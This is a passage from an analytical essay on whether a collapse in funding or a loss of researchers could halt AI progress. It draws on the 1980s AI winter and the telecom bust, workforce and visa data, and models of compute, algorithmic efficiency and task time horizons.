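DARPA's leaders saved many Strategic Computing projects and most of the budget by shifting the programme from machine intelligence towards fast numerical computers. They published no annual report on the programme after 1988, and its budget line disappeared in 1993. Funding for basic research declined even more slowly. The DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, about 9% a year.

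People in companies suffered sooner than those in universities. Investors stopped backing AI startups, and company teams carried on under other names. IntelliCorp's research leader left in October 1987 for a more stable position at Stanford, and without him his colleagues stopped integrating their parts of the product. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports that established professors mostly stayed but that grants became scarcer, which left fewer openings for students and postdocs. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

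Technical progress did not track funding. In 1986 researchers published an influential method for training neural networks with several layers, and in 1988 a new framework for reasoning with probabilities. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language processing, and in 1996 banks began using neural networks to read cheques. Most of the boom's money had gone to rule-based systems, so the end of the boom may have helped rival methods by discrediting the dominant approach. Neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s, partly because they needed so much data and computing power. More generous funding might have helped them spread sooner, but it might also have gone to more rule-based systems.

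AI researchers in the 1990s also benefited from cheaper computers that other customers had paid to develop. If AI funding stopped today, researchers could rely less on this benefit, because chipmakers' research budgets now depend heavily on AI orders.

### The telecom bust and what it left behind

The telecom bust resembles today's boom more closely in how companies paid for construction. In the late 1990s, telecom carriers borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. When investors lost confidence after 2000, carriers that had counted on borrowing again could not repay their debts. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Heavily indebted neoclouds such as CoreWeave are in a position similar to that of those carriers.

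The networks survived the bankruptcies. Much of the new fibre was "dark", meaning that no one had yet connected the equipment that sends light through it. New owners could buy it for far less than it had cost to lay. Internet traffic kept growing, so anyone who took the bankruptcies as evidence that the internet wasn't useful would have been badly wrong. Senator uses the internet as his example of a boom whose expectations eventually came true, despite trouble after the hype of the late 1990s.

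A collapse in AI might leave behind something less useful than fibre. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, but a chip's speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a buyer five years later can get the same compute from new chips for about 19% of the original price, and will use less electricity too. The old chips would then be worth at most 19% of their original price, even if they still worked.

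The effect of a collapse therefore depends heavily on how soon investment recovers. If companies have been buying 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, as the hyperscalers' recent spending implies, about 84% of their stock is less than two years old when they stop. A new owner who immediately takes over those chips gets nearly modern equipment without the old debts, and will keep running it as long as customers pay more than the cost of power and upkeep. A bankruptcy alone therefore need not take any compute out of use. But if investors stay away as long as they did from AI after 1987, almost none of those chips will be worth running when investment resumes.

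Buildings and power connections are more like fibre, because they stay useful for years. They account for roughly a quarter to a third of Microsoft's recent capital spending, so if a recovery came late, a minority of what companies had paid for would still be usable. Trained models and published methods would also remain, since they don't wear out. Similarly, most makers of expert systems disappeared, but database companies such as Oracle built rule-based processing into their own products.

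### How far the comparison goes

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to changes of mind in government: a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The first two still hold. A handful of developers train the leading models, and their computers cost much more, relative to other research, than anything DARPA bought.

The third has changed completely. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the National Research Council put the whole North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year in the late 1990s. Revenue on today's scale would keep many existing data centres running if investors lost confidence, though it might not pay for larger ones.

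AI also has more funders today, so no single official could do what Schwartz did. But many of these funders rely on the same forecasts, so they could still pull out at around the same time. In the 1980s, companies, venture investors and DARPA were separate sources of money too, and they lost interest within a few years of one another.

These cases are weak evidence of how likely a stop is, because people remember them for having ended badly. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas and reached the market at about the same time, through startups with university ties. Databases became standard in almost every large company, but expert systems did not, largely because customers had to hire scarce experts to run them. Today's AI looks more like databases in this respect, since people can use it without training.

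AI funding has collapsed once or twice in the 70 years since researchers first met under the name of artificial intelligence, depending on whether Haigh is right about the 1970s. That gives a crude rate of 1.4% to 2.9% a year. The risk is probably higher after several years of rapidly rising spending and debt, but we can't estimate how much higher from three cases. The existence of warnings doesn't help either, because McDermott gave a good one three years before the market turned in 1987, while CSET's 2022 warning came before the largest expansion of AI spending so far.

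The cases are more informative about how quickly funding collapses. Where a government agency paid, existing contracts and a slow budget process spread the cuts over several years. Where companies depended on new borrowing, as in telecommunications, large builders failed within about two years of the market's peak. The hyperscalers are somewhere in between, since they can revise their plans every quarter but depend less on lenders than the telecommunications companies did.

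## Whether a loss of researchers could stop progress

A developer with money and chips still needs people who know how to use them, as IntelliCorp found when its research leader left in 1987. A shortage of people could hold back AI today in three ways. Developers may find too few new researchers to keep their workforce growing. They may depend on a small group whose knowledge comes from years of expensive training runs and is mostly unwritten. Or many people may leave at once, for instance after a visa ruling, a dispute over safety or a crash in the value of their shares.

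### The size, growth and pay of the workforce

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its headcount grew 2.7-fold per year. OpenAI, which had about 3,000 employees in March 2025, planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). In one earlier year, apparently 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information.

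These figures overstate the growth in researchers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees are in support roles and that companies count their staff differently. In Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings*, the rise in openings was concentrated in technical jobs helping customers deploy AI, though postings count openings rather than hires. Semafor likewise linked OpenAI's hiring to a push to sell to businesses. The number of people who actually improve the models is probably growing by much less than 2.7 times a year.

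Judging by published papers, the supply of new researchers is growing even more slowly. 80,000 Hours reports that the yearly number of machine learning papers has doubled roughly every two years, or grown 1.4 times a year. The leading developers can hire faster than that for a while by drawing people from universities and other companies, much as they have taken a growing share of the world's chips. But at its recent rate Anthropic would employ about 350,000 people by the end of 2030, so its growth has to slow. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly in the early 2030s unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. It thinks that if growth in both compute and researchers slowed dramatically, progress that would have taken two years might take five to seven. That delay would be large, but forecasters could see it coming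 years ahead.

*Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, found that some frontier companies were at least doubling their workforce each year while tripling the capital they received. Because money has been growing faster than staff, much of the competition for people is over pay, most of which is in shares. At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and holders could already exercise about half of these by value. Anthropic also had $23.7 billion of restricted stock (shares that employees receive if they stay) still to record as an expense, over an average of about 2.1 years. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or $2 million per employee, and senior researchers presumably get far more than this average.

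Anthropic can afford this because its revenue per employee has grown even faster than its headcount. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the latest twelve months, up from $1.4 million the year before.

### What researchers add to progress

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much progress a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a version for AI with two inputs: experimental compute E, which researchers use to test ideas, and research labour L. If A is the efficiency of algorithms, then

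dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.

The share α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The exponent λ is the return to doing more research at once, and falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The term β captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage rate of improvement is proportional to A^(−β), so with β = 1 it halves every time algorithms become twice as efficient, unless the inputs grow to compensate. Over time, the rate settles where growth in the inputs just offsets the growing difficulty:

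growth in A = (λ/β) × [(1−α)g_E + α·g_L],

where g_E and g_L are the logarithmic growth rates of compute and labour.

As an illustration, if α = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, and each year experimental compute grows by a factor of 3.5 and research labour by a factor of 1.3, algorithms improve by a factor of √(3.5 × 1.3), or 2.13, a year. The compute figure is midway between the annual growth in compute spending that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives for Anthropic (a factor of 4) and OpenAI (a factor of 3). The table compares this case with estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and his co-authors took from earlier work, α ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95, with staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year.

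| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Illustration | Estimates for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and staff both keep growing | 2.13× | 2.00× |
| Staff stop growing | 1.87× | 1.48× |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 1.14× | 1.35× |

Under the OpenAI estimates, a hiring freeze harms algorithmic progress nearly as much as a freeze on experimental compute. In the illustration, it does much less harm. We don't know which is closer to the truth. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

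Staff matter less for AI progress as a whole, because compute is used both to run experiments and to train models. If training compute also grows 3.5 times a year, a hiring freeze slows the growth of effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, by about 7% in the illustration and 15% on the OpenAI estimates. Freezing all compute while hiring continues slows it by 94% and 85% respectively. Whitfill and colleagues found a similar imbalance for time horizons. Halving the growth of compute while OpenAI's staff kept growing would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in their main model, which leaves out researchers.

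Unlike a hiring freeze, sudden departures would slow algorithmic progress immediately. If half the researchers in the illustration left overnight, the rate of progress would drop by about 29%, because √0.5 is 0.71. Algorithms would then improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 2.13. If the remaining staff grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, as before, the shortfall would shrink to about 16% after one year and 8% after two, since the easier ideas that nobody had time to pursue would still be available. Algorithms would remain about five and a half months behind their old path permanently. An immediate 90% cut in the rate would require 99% of the researchers to leave.

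That last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data behind the formula, which also assumes that all researchers are equally useful. Suppose instead that 5% of the staff supply half of the effective labour, because they know why earlier training runs failed or how to keep 100,000 chips working together. Losing them would do as much harm as losing half of a workforce in which everyone was equally skilled, and new recruits could not replace them quickly.

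Losing researchers threatens a single company much more than the industry. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic moves knowledge from one frontier developer to another, as the Bakers did when they left Carnegie Mellon for IBM, and overall progress may hardly slow. Anthropic told its investors that talent was "one of our most important advantages". According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the risks it disclosed extend to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

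### When money and people leave together

When a company pays employees in shares, its ability to keep them depends partly on investors' confidence. Anthropic's options have an average exercise price of $2.89, and the company sold shares for $83 each in November. If the shares fell 90%, to $8.30, an average option would still be worth exercising, but the gain would shrink from about $80 to $5.40. Restricted stock would lose 90% of its value. People who joined recently, when the shares were already expensive, would lose most of their expected pay.

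A company with enough cash can use it to make up the loss. Replacing $11 billion a year of share awards with cash would take about 17% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the company has ample savings. A developer with stalled revenue and large compute commitments would find this much harder, because money spent on keeping staff would leave less for chips.

Success can also make it easier for a company's staff to leave. In April 2026 a group of shareholders that included current and former Anthropic employees sold shares for about $4.66 billion. After the IPO, eligible holders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and may sell a further 35% once Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, IBTimes UK reported. Some early employees will then be rich enough never to work again. But about $48 billion of the options at the end of June had not yet vested,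 and employees usually forfeit unvested options when they leave.

Layoffs link funding and talent more directly. Microsoft's recent offer of voluntary departures suggests that a company under pressure may give up staff before chips. If spending on chips and staff levelled off, compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year because chips get cheaper, but the workforce would stop growing. In the illustration, algorithms would then improve by a factor of 1.18 a year, compared with 1.35 if staff kept growing. Whitfill and colleagues consider a joint slowdown in compute and staff plausible, since the same investment pays for both.

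If one developer fails, its rivals can hire the best of its laid-off researchers within weeks. If all developers are cutting back, those researchers may move to finance, other software or biology, and their knowledge becomes more out of date the longer they stay away. Students react too, but the effect on research takes years. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 would join a developer in 2031, so a fall in applications now would hardly affect research before then. The scarcity of grants after 1987 had a similarly slow effect. A loss of talent is therefore more likely to delay the recovery from a funding stop than to make the stop more abrupt.

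### Immigration rules

Governments can cut the supply of researchers even when investors are eager. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain new petitions under the H-1B programme, which lets American employers hire skilled foreigners temporarily. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee in June 2026, although another judge had upheld it. The government has appealed, and court orders block it from collecting the fee in the meantime. The White House has nevertheless extended the measure to 21 September 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The administration has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee, which would be added to the first if both survived.

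The fees alone would not stop a frontier developer from hiring. Anthropic had 219 H-1B beneficiaries approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Paying both fees for all of them would have cost about $45 million, equal to six hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Universities and young companies, where many future frontier researchers train, can't pay $200,000 a person so easily. Any effect the fees have on AI progress will probably come slowly, through these universities and companies.

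Actions against current employees could be faster. Rahman also reported that the administration had proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers can stay in the country after losing their jobs. A researcher laid off in a funding crisis would then have little or no time to find another American employer, so a loss of funding would lead more quickly to a loss of researchers. The State Department has already told H-1B applicants to make their social media profiles public for review.

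Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI regulation could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It has some reason to worry, because the government has already designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. But it has not claimed that any such visa action has begun. Companies also list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, so the visa warning is weak evidence of how likely the danger is.

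If the 219 people approved for H-1B visas all still worked at Anthropic, they would make up about 4% of its staff. Losing them all at once would lower the rate of algorithmic progress by about 2% in the illustration. Anthropic's actual exposure is larger because many foreign researchers hold other visas, and it could be larger still if that 4% included disproportionately many leading researchers. In 2023 Anthropic told the government that it struggled to hire exceptional AI experts because too few Americans had the qualifications. Even so, a policy aimed at one company would leave its rivals free to hire whoever could stay, and employers abroad could hire the rest.

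### Resignations over safety

Researchers may also leave because they think their employer is building something dangerous. A few resignations at a time would do little direct harm to progress. In the illustration, losing 1% of researchers lowers the rate of improvement by 0.5%, and losing 10% lowers it by 5%. The researchers most likely to resign over safety probably work on it, and losing them may not limit the next model's capabilities.

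Anthropic could be more vulnerable than most AI companies to a mass departure, because it says it recruits people who "share our mission". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it was playing down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Employees who joined because they expected more caution might reach the same conclusion. A large group could then leave together after an accident, especially if they could afford to give up their remaining shares.

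Resignations would stop progress only if the researchers left frontier research altogether and their colleagues at rival companies did the same. Otherwise, their departure would mostly change which company was ahead. Resignations might have more effect through politics. If a well-known researcher resigns and warns a legislature about what the company is building, the warning may slow the company more than losing the researcher does.

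### Replacing researchers with AI

AI systems now do some of the work that developers would otherwise need new researchers to do. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's report on the prospectus. In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

That can't mean 45 times as much research. If research labour had grown that much in about two years, the pace of algorithmic progress should have roughly doubled, even in the illustration where labour counts for only half. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic is only one developer and models built with this help may not be out yet. But it suggests that much of the extra code does little to speed up the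 work that limits the pace of research.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure. It announced in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure, so outsiders can't easily check them. If the figure is accurate, and Claude kept doing the same amount of work after half the human researchers left, research labour would fall by 37% instead of 50%, and the rate of progress would fall by about 21% instead of 29%. This estimate is optimistic, because the remaining researchers would also have to supervise Claude's work.

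According to 80,000 Hours, employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project puts the speedup for coders at AI companies closer to 2 times. But coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it takes up half of their time, coding four times as fast makes them 1.6 times as productive overall, and even instant coding would only double their productivity. The rest of the work includes choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean, which are the skills of the small group whose loss would hurt a developer most.

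Developers intend to automate that part as well. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of Anthropic's business plan. Even if this fully succeeded, compute for experiments would still be scarce. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examines a formula in which labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in the formula above. At the degree of substitutability it discusses, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Under the same formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, losing half the human staff would slow progress by 30%, close to the 29% above. The choice of formula therefore affects the estimated gain from AI much more than the estimated loss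 from departures.

AI systems that do research also need compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Twelve such doublings would multiply it 4,096-fold, so this growth can't last long even with generous budgets. If a developer lost researchers to visa problems or resignations while it had plenty of money, it could buy more compute and have AI do some of their work. If funding stopped, those agents would compete with experiments, training runs and paying customers for the same limited supply of chips.

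## How soon AI capabilities would slow after a funding stop

If investors stopped paying for further growth in compute tomorrow, AI developers would still have more compute next year than they have now. Chipmakers would deliver existing orders, builders would finish data centres that were already funded, and owners would keep running any machine that earned more than it cost to run. Researchers would also have methods they hadn't yet applied at full scale. AI capabilities would therefore slow gradually, even if funding stopped abruptly.

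### What is already in the pipeline

Suppose a developer whose chips last four years has bought 3.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, and its budget then stops growing. Chips keep getting cheaper, so its purchases still grow 1.4-fold a year. Its total stock grows faster at first because it has few old chips to retire. The stock grows 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second, 1.5-fold in the third and 1.4-fold from the fourth year on. These figures assume that compute arrives in the year the developer pays for it. Data centres take longer than that to build, so growth would probably start to slow a year or so after the stop.

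Developers can also improve their models by making fuller use of methods they already have, such as reinforcement learning. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model o3 as on the previous one, o1. He guessed that developers could increase the amount roughly another 30-fold with the chips they already owned. A shortage of training tasks that a computer could check was holding them back, but they were quickly making more.

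If each new model scales up tenfold, a 30-fold reserve lasts about one and a half generations. Greenblatt was writing in May 2025, so developers have probably used up most of it. The next funding stop might come when no comparable reserve is left, or shortly after someone has found a new one, and this could change when capabilities slow by a year or more.

### How long algorithmic progress would take to halve

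A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in about two or three years if developers stopped adding any compute or staff, a harsher case than a funding stop. The commenter is evidently Greenblatt, because his signed post of 2 May 2025 repeats a lag of "maybe 2-3 years" and refers readers to his discussion of it elsewhere.

Greenblatt expected a lag for several reasons. Developers need time to work out how to do a much larger training run without spoiling it, and where its data will come from. Researchers limited to the same machines run out of good experiments slowly. Companies that are no longer racing to expand can learn to use their existing chips and employees better. He thought if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. He called this two-to-three-year lag a low-confidence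 guess and offered no data for it.

The research formula from the previous section allows a rough check. If compute and staff stay fixed, algorithms improve more slowly only because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The time until the rate of improvement halves is then

1 ÷ (β × g),

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and g is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency just before the freeze. If algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, g is 1.10. With β = 1, their rate of improvement halves in 11 months. Greenblatt's two to three years require β to be between about 0.3 and 0.45.

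In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that β is between 0.3 and 1. Greenblatt's guess therefore fits only the slower end of this range. The formula leaves out Greenblatt's point about companies learning to use what they have, which may explain part of the difference.

Ege Erdil argued that growth in compute drives algorithmic progress. Seth Herd replied, in a comment under Greenblatt's post, that companies would put more effort into algorithms once compute became a worse investment, so algorithmic progress might even speed up. Companies probably would shift their effort, but testing a new algorithm also takes compute, and a company that can't afford more chips may not be able to afford more researchers either.

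### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what happens to AI systems' time horizons when compute slows. They start by assuming that the time horizon H depends only on effective compute, the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

H = F(A × C).

F can be any smooth function. When two quantities are multiplied together, their logarithmic growth rates add up, so

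growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

They then need to know how fast A grows. Their main model uses a simpler version of the research formula, in which experimental compute E is the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

If E grows steadily, growth in A again settles at a fixed rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

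Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, A covers half the distance to this settled rate within months. They also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of all the compute a developer spends on research and development. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if γ is also constant, which makes F a power law. Everything before the last term is then constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

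To find the fixed number, they estimated OpenAI's spending on R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and converted dollars into FLOP. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so the number is close to 1. The time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If the budget stayed flat, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year, and the time horizon would eventually double only every 25 months.

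The past trends alone don't establish that compute caused the longer horizons, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The causal claim depends on the equations, and the least certain is the one in which only compute improves algorithms.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model's assumption that γ is constant can be tested separately. If it holds, AI systems trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Lines for different algorithms should have the same slope.

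Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods and data. The researchers inferred most time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

They had 30 data points, each a model's result on one benchmark, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

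The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. This may be because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little text for its size and used its compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model. R² rose to 0.949, and the slope was about 0.45. At that slope, ten times as much of this effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

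This supports the straight-line relation but not the rest of the model. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly with less experimental compute. The 30 points are not independent observations, because they come from only two families and several describe the same model on different benchmarks. The authors do not consider the evidence decisive.

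Combining the slope with METR's data gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, including progress in the training that follows the main run, of 3.5 times a year. This is close to the usual estimate of three times a year, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

### A four-year delay, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030 in their forecast, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The researchers assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

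| Milestone | Delay caused by slower compute |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because AI systems are further from reaching them when the slowdown begins. A system's horizon at 80% success is much shorter than at 50%, so more of its growth to one month happens at the slower pace. The case with diminishing returns treats the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data as real and lets γ fall as compute rises. This raises R² to 0.972, though a more flexible curve will always fit at least as well. The difference between a two-year and a seven-year delay comes from a slight bend in a small dataset, so these estimates are very uncertain.

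This scenario is also milder than a funding stop, because OpenAI's spending was going to keep growing and the slowdown was more than two years away.

METR's newer measurements show time horizons doubling every four months since 2024, which doesn't fit the steady trend the forecast assumes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Growth in training compute did not speed up in the same way. So either a given rise in compute now lengthens time horizons more than before, or algorithms have improved for reasons besides the growth of compute.

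At the newer pace, AI systems would reach the level that Whitfill and colleagues expected in 2029 by around the end of 2027. They would then complete one-month tasks with 50% success before the modelled slowdown began, so 2033 is probably much too late an estimate for that milestone if compute stays on trend until then.

The proportional relationship could still hold with a new constant. In that case, a drop in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year would make each doubling take about three and a half times as long, whatever the starting pace. A doubling time of four months would lengthen to 14 months, instead of the 25 months estimated from the slower starting pace. But if much of the recent speed came from the one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, that speed would fade as the room for expansion ran out, and doublings would take longer than 14 months.

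Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of what matters for AGI. They are based on software and research tasks, and Kwa considers them too poorly defined to settle whether each doubling is easier than the last. He found that different answers could move the forecast arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### The first years after a stop

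The settled growth rates don't cover the period that matters most for noticing a funding stop. The table combines the developer's stock of chips from the start of this section with the equations of Whitfill and colleagues. Before the stop, compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow 3.3-fold a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table sets λ equal to β and γ to one half. The last two columns use the two ends of Kwa's range for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

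| Year after the stop | Growth of installed compute | Horizon doubles every… (β = 1) | Horizon doubles every… (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.3× | 7 months | 7 months |
| First | 2.0× | 10 months | 9 months |
| Second | 1.7× | 13 months | 11 months |
| Third | 1.5× | 16 months | 13 months |
| Fourth | 1.4× | 20 months | 15 months |
| Fifth | 1.4× | 21 months | 17 months |
| Long run | 1.4× | 25 months | 25 months |

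Progress falls to half its old pace after about two years if β is 1 and about three years if β is 0.3. This happens to match Greenblatt's range, although he was guessing about algorithms alone under a complete freeze. Deliveries of hardware that companies had already paid for would delay the slowdown in both cases, perhaps by a year.

During the first year after a funding stop, people watching only the latest models could reasonably conclude that it hadn't mattered. At the end of that year, time horizons would be only three or four months behind the old trend, a gap that one delayed product release could explain. After three years, they would be 13 to 16 months behind.

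These figures are for a developer whose spending stays flat. One that had to halve its spending would slow sooner, and one that went bankrupt might stop training. The equations also leave out the months developers need to train and test a better model after they get new compute.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that only experimental compute improves algorithms, which excludes one way of escaping a slowdown. Better AI could do more of the research, which would produce still better AI, and so on without any new chips. They acknowledge this and say that their forecasts hold only until such a process takes over.

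Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI research is to that point. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. It can if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms.

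The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1. They estimate how capabilities rise with effective compute from Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points and a threefold gain about 7. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points have to raise research effort about threefold, since otherwise the next threefold gain would take longer. That requires each point to make AI research roughly 15% more productive.

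Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is too little for the process to sustain itself, but the percentage has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon be high enough.

The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would already exceed. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, if research effort has been growing much faster than threefold and its return is therefore lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

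Even below the threshold, this feedback would make progress slow more gradually after a funding stop. At three-fifths of the threshold strength, it would offset three-fifths of the slowdown caused by ideas getting harder to find. Under a complete freeze with β = 1, the rate of algorithmic progress would then take a little over two years to halve, instead of 11 months. This may be the best reason to take Greenblatt's estimate seriously, although AI agents were much less useful for research when he made it.

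AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them, even making that step free would cut the total cost by only half. Further progress would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which research accelerates for a while and then stalls. A spurt just after a funding stop could hide the slowdown.

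They also cite evidence that methods for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 at small scale. If some new methods help only in bigger training runs, the gains from better algorithms would also shrink once those runs stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out because they assume that an algorithmic improvement multiplies any amount of compute by the same factor, so the delays they estimate may be too short.

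Kwa is more optimistic about automated research. In his model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies human effort on each remaining task by 1 ÷ (1 − f). He assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research by January 2026. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its growth falls from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. In the median simulation, automation still passes 99% in about 2032.

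Kwa concluded that any reasonable forecasting model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress hits a wall. He defined a wall as a combination of three conditions: growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no one finds a better architecture, and developers find no new kind of training worth spending their resources on. On this view, a funding stop would be only one part of a wall.

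Kwa's model doesn't show that automated research could make up for an earlier stop. At 99% automation, human effort on each remaining task is 100 times what it would be without AI, but this speeds up research only about 1.6- to 5-fold because labour has a fairly small weight in his formula. Most of the growth in research output comes from compute. Three more years of 2.6-fold annual growth would multiply compute by almost 18, while three years of 1.4-fold annual growth would multiply it by less than 3. A stop in 2027 would therefore remove much of the compute that his simulations use to reach 99% automation. Kwa also describes the parameters as educated guesses and says the model took about 15 hours of work.

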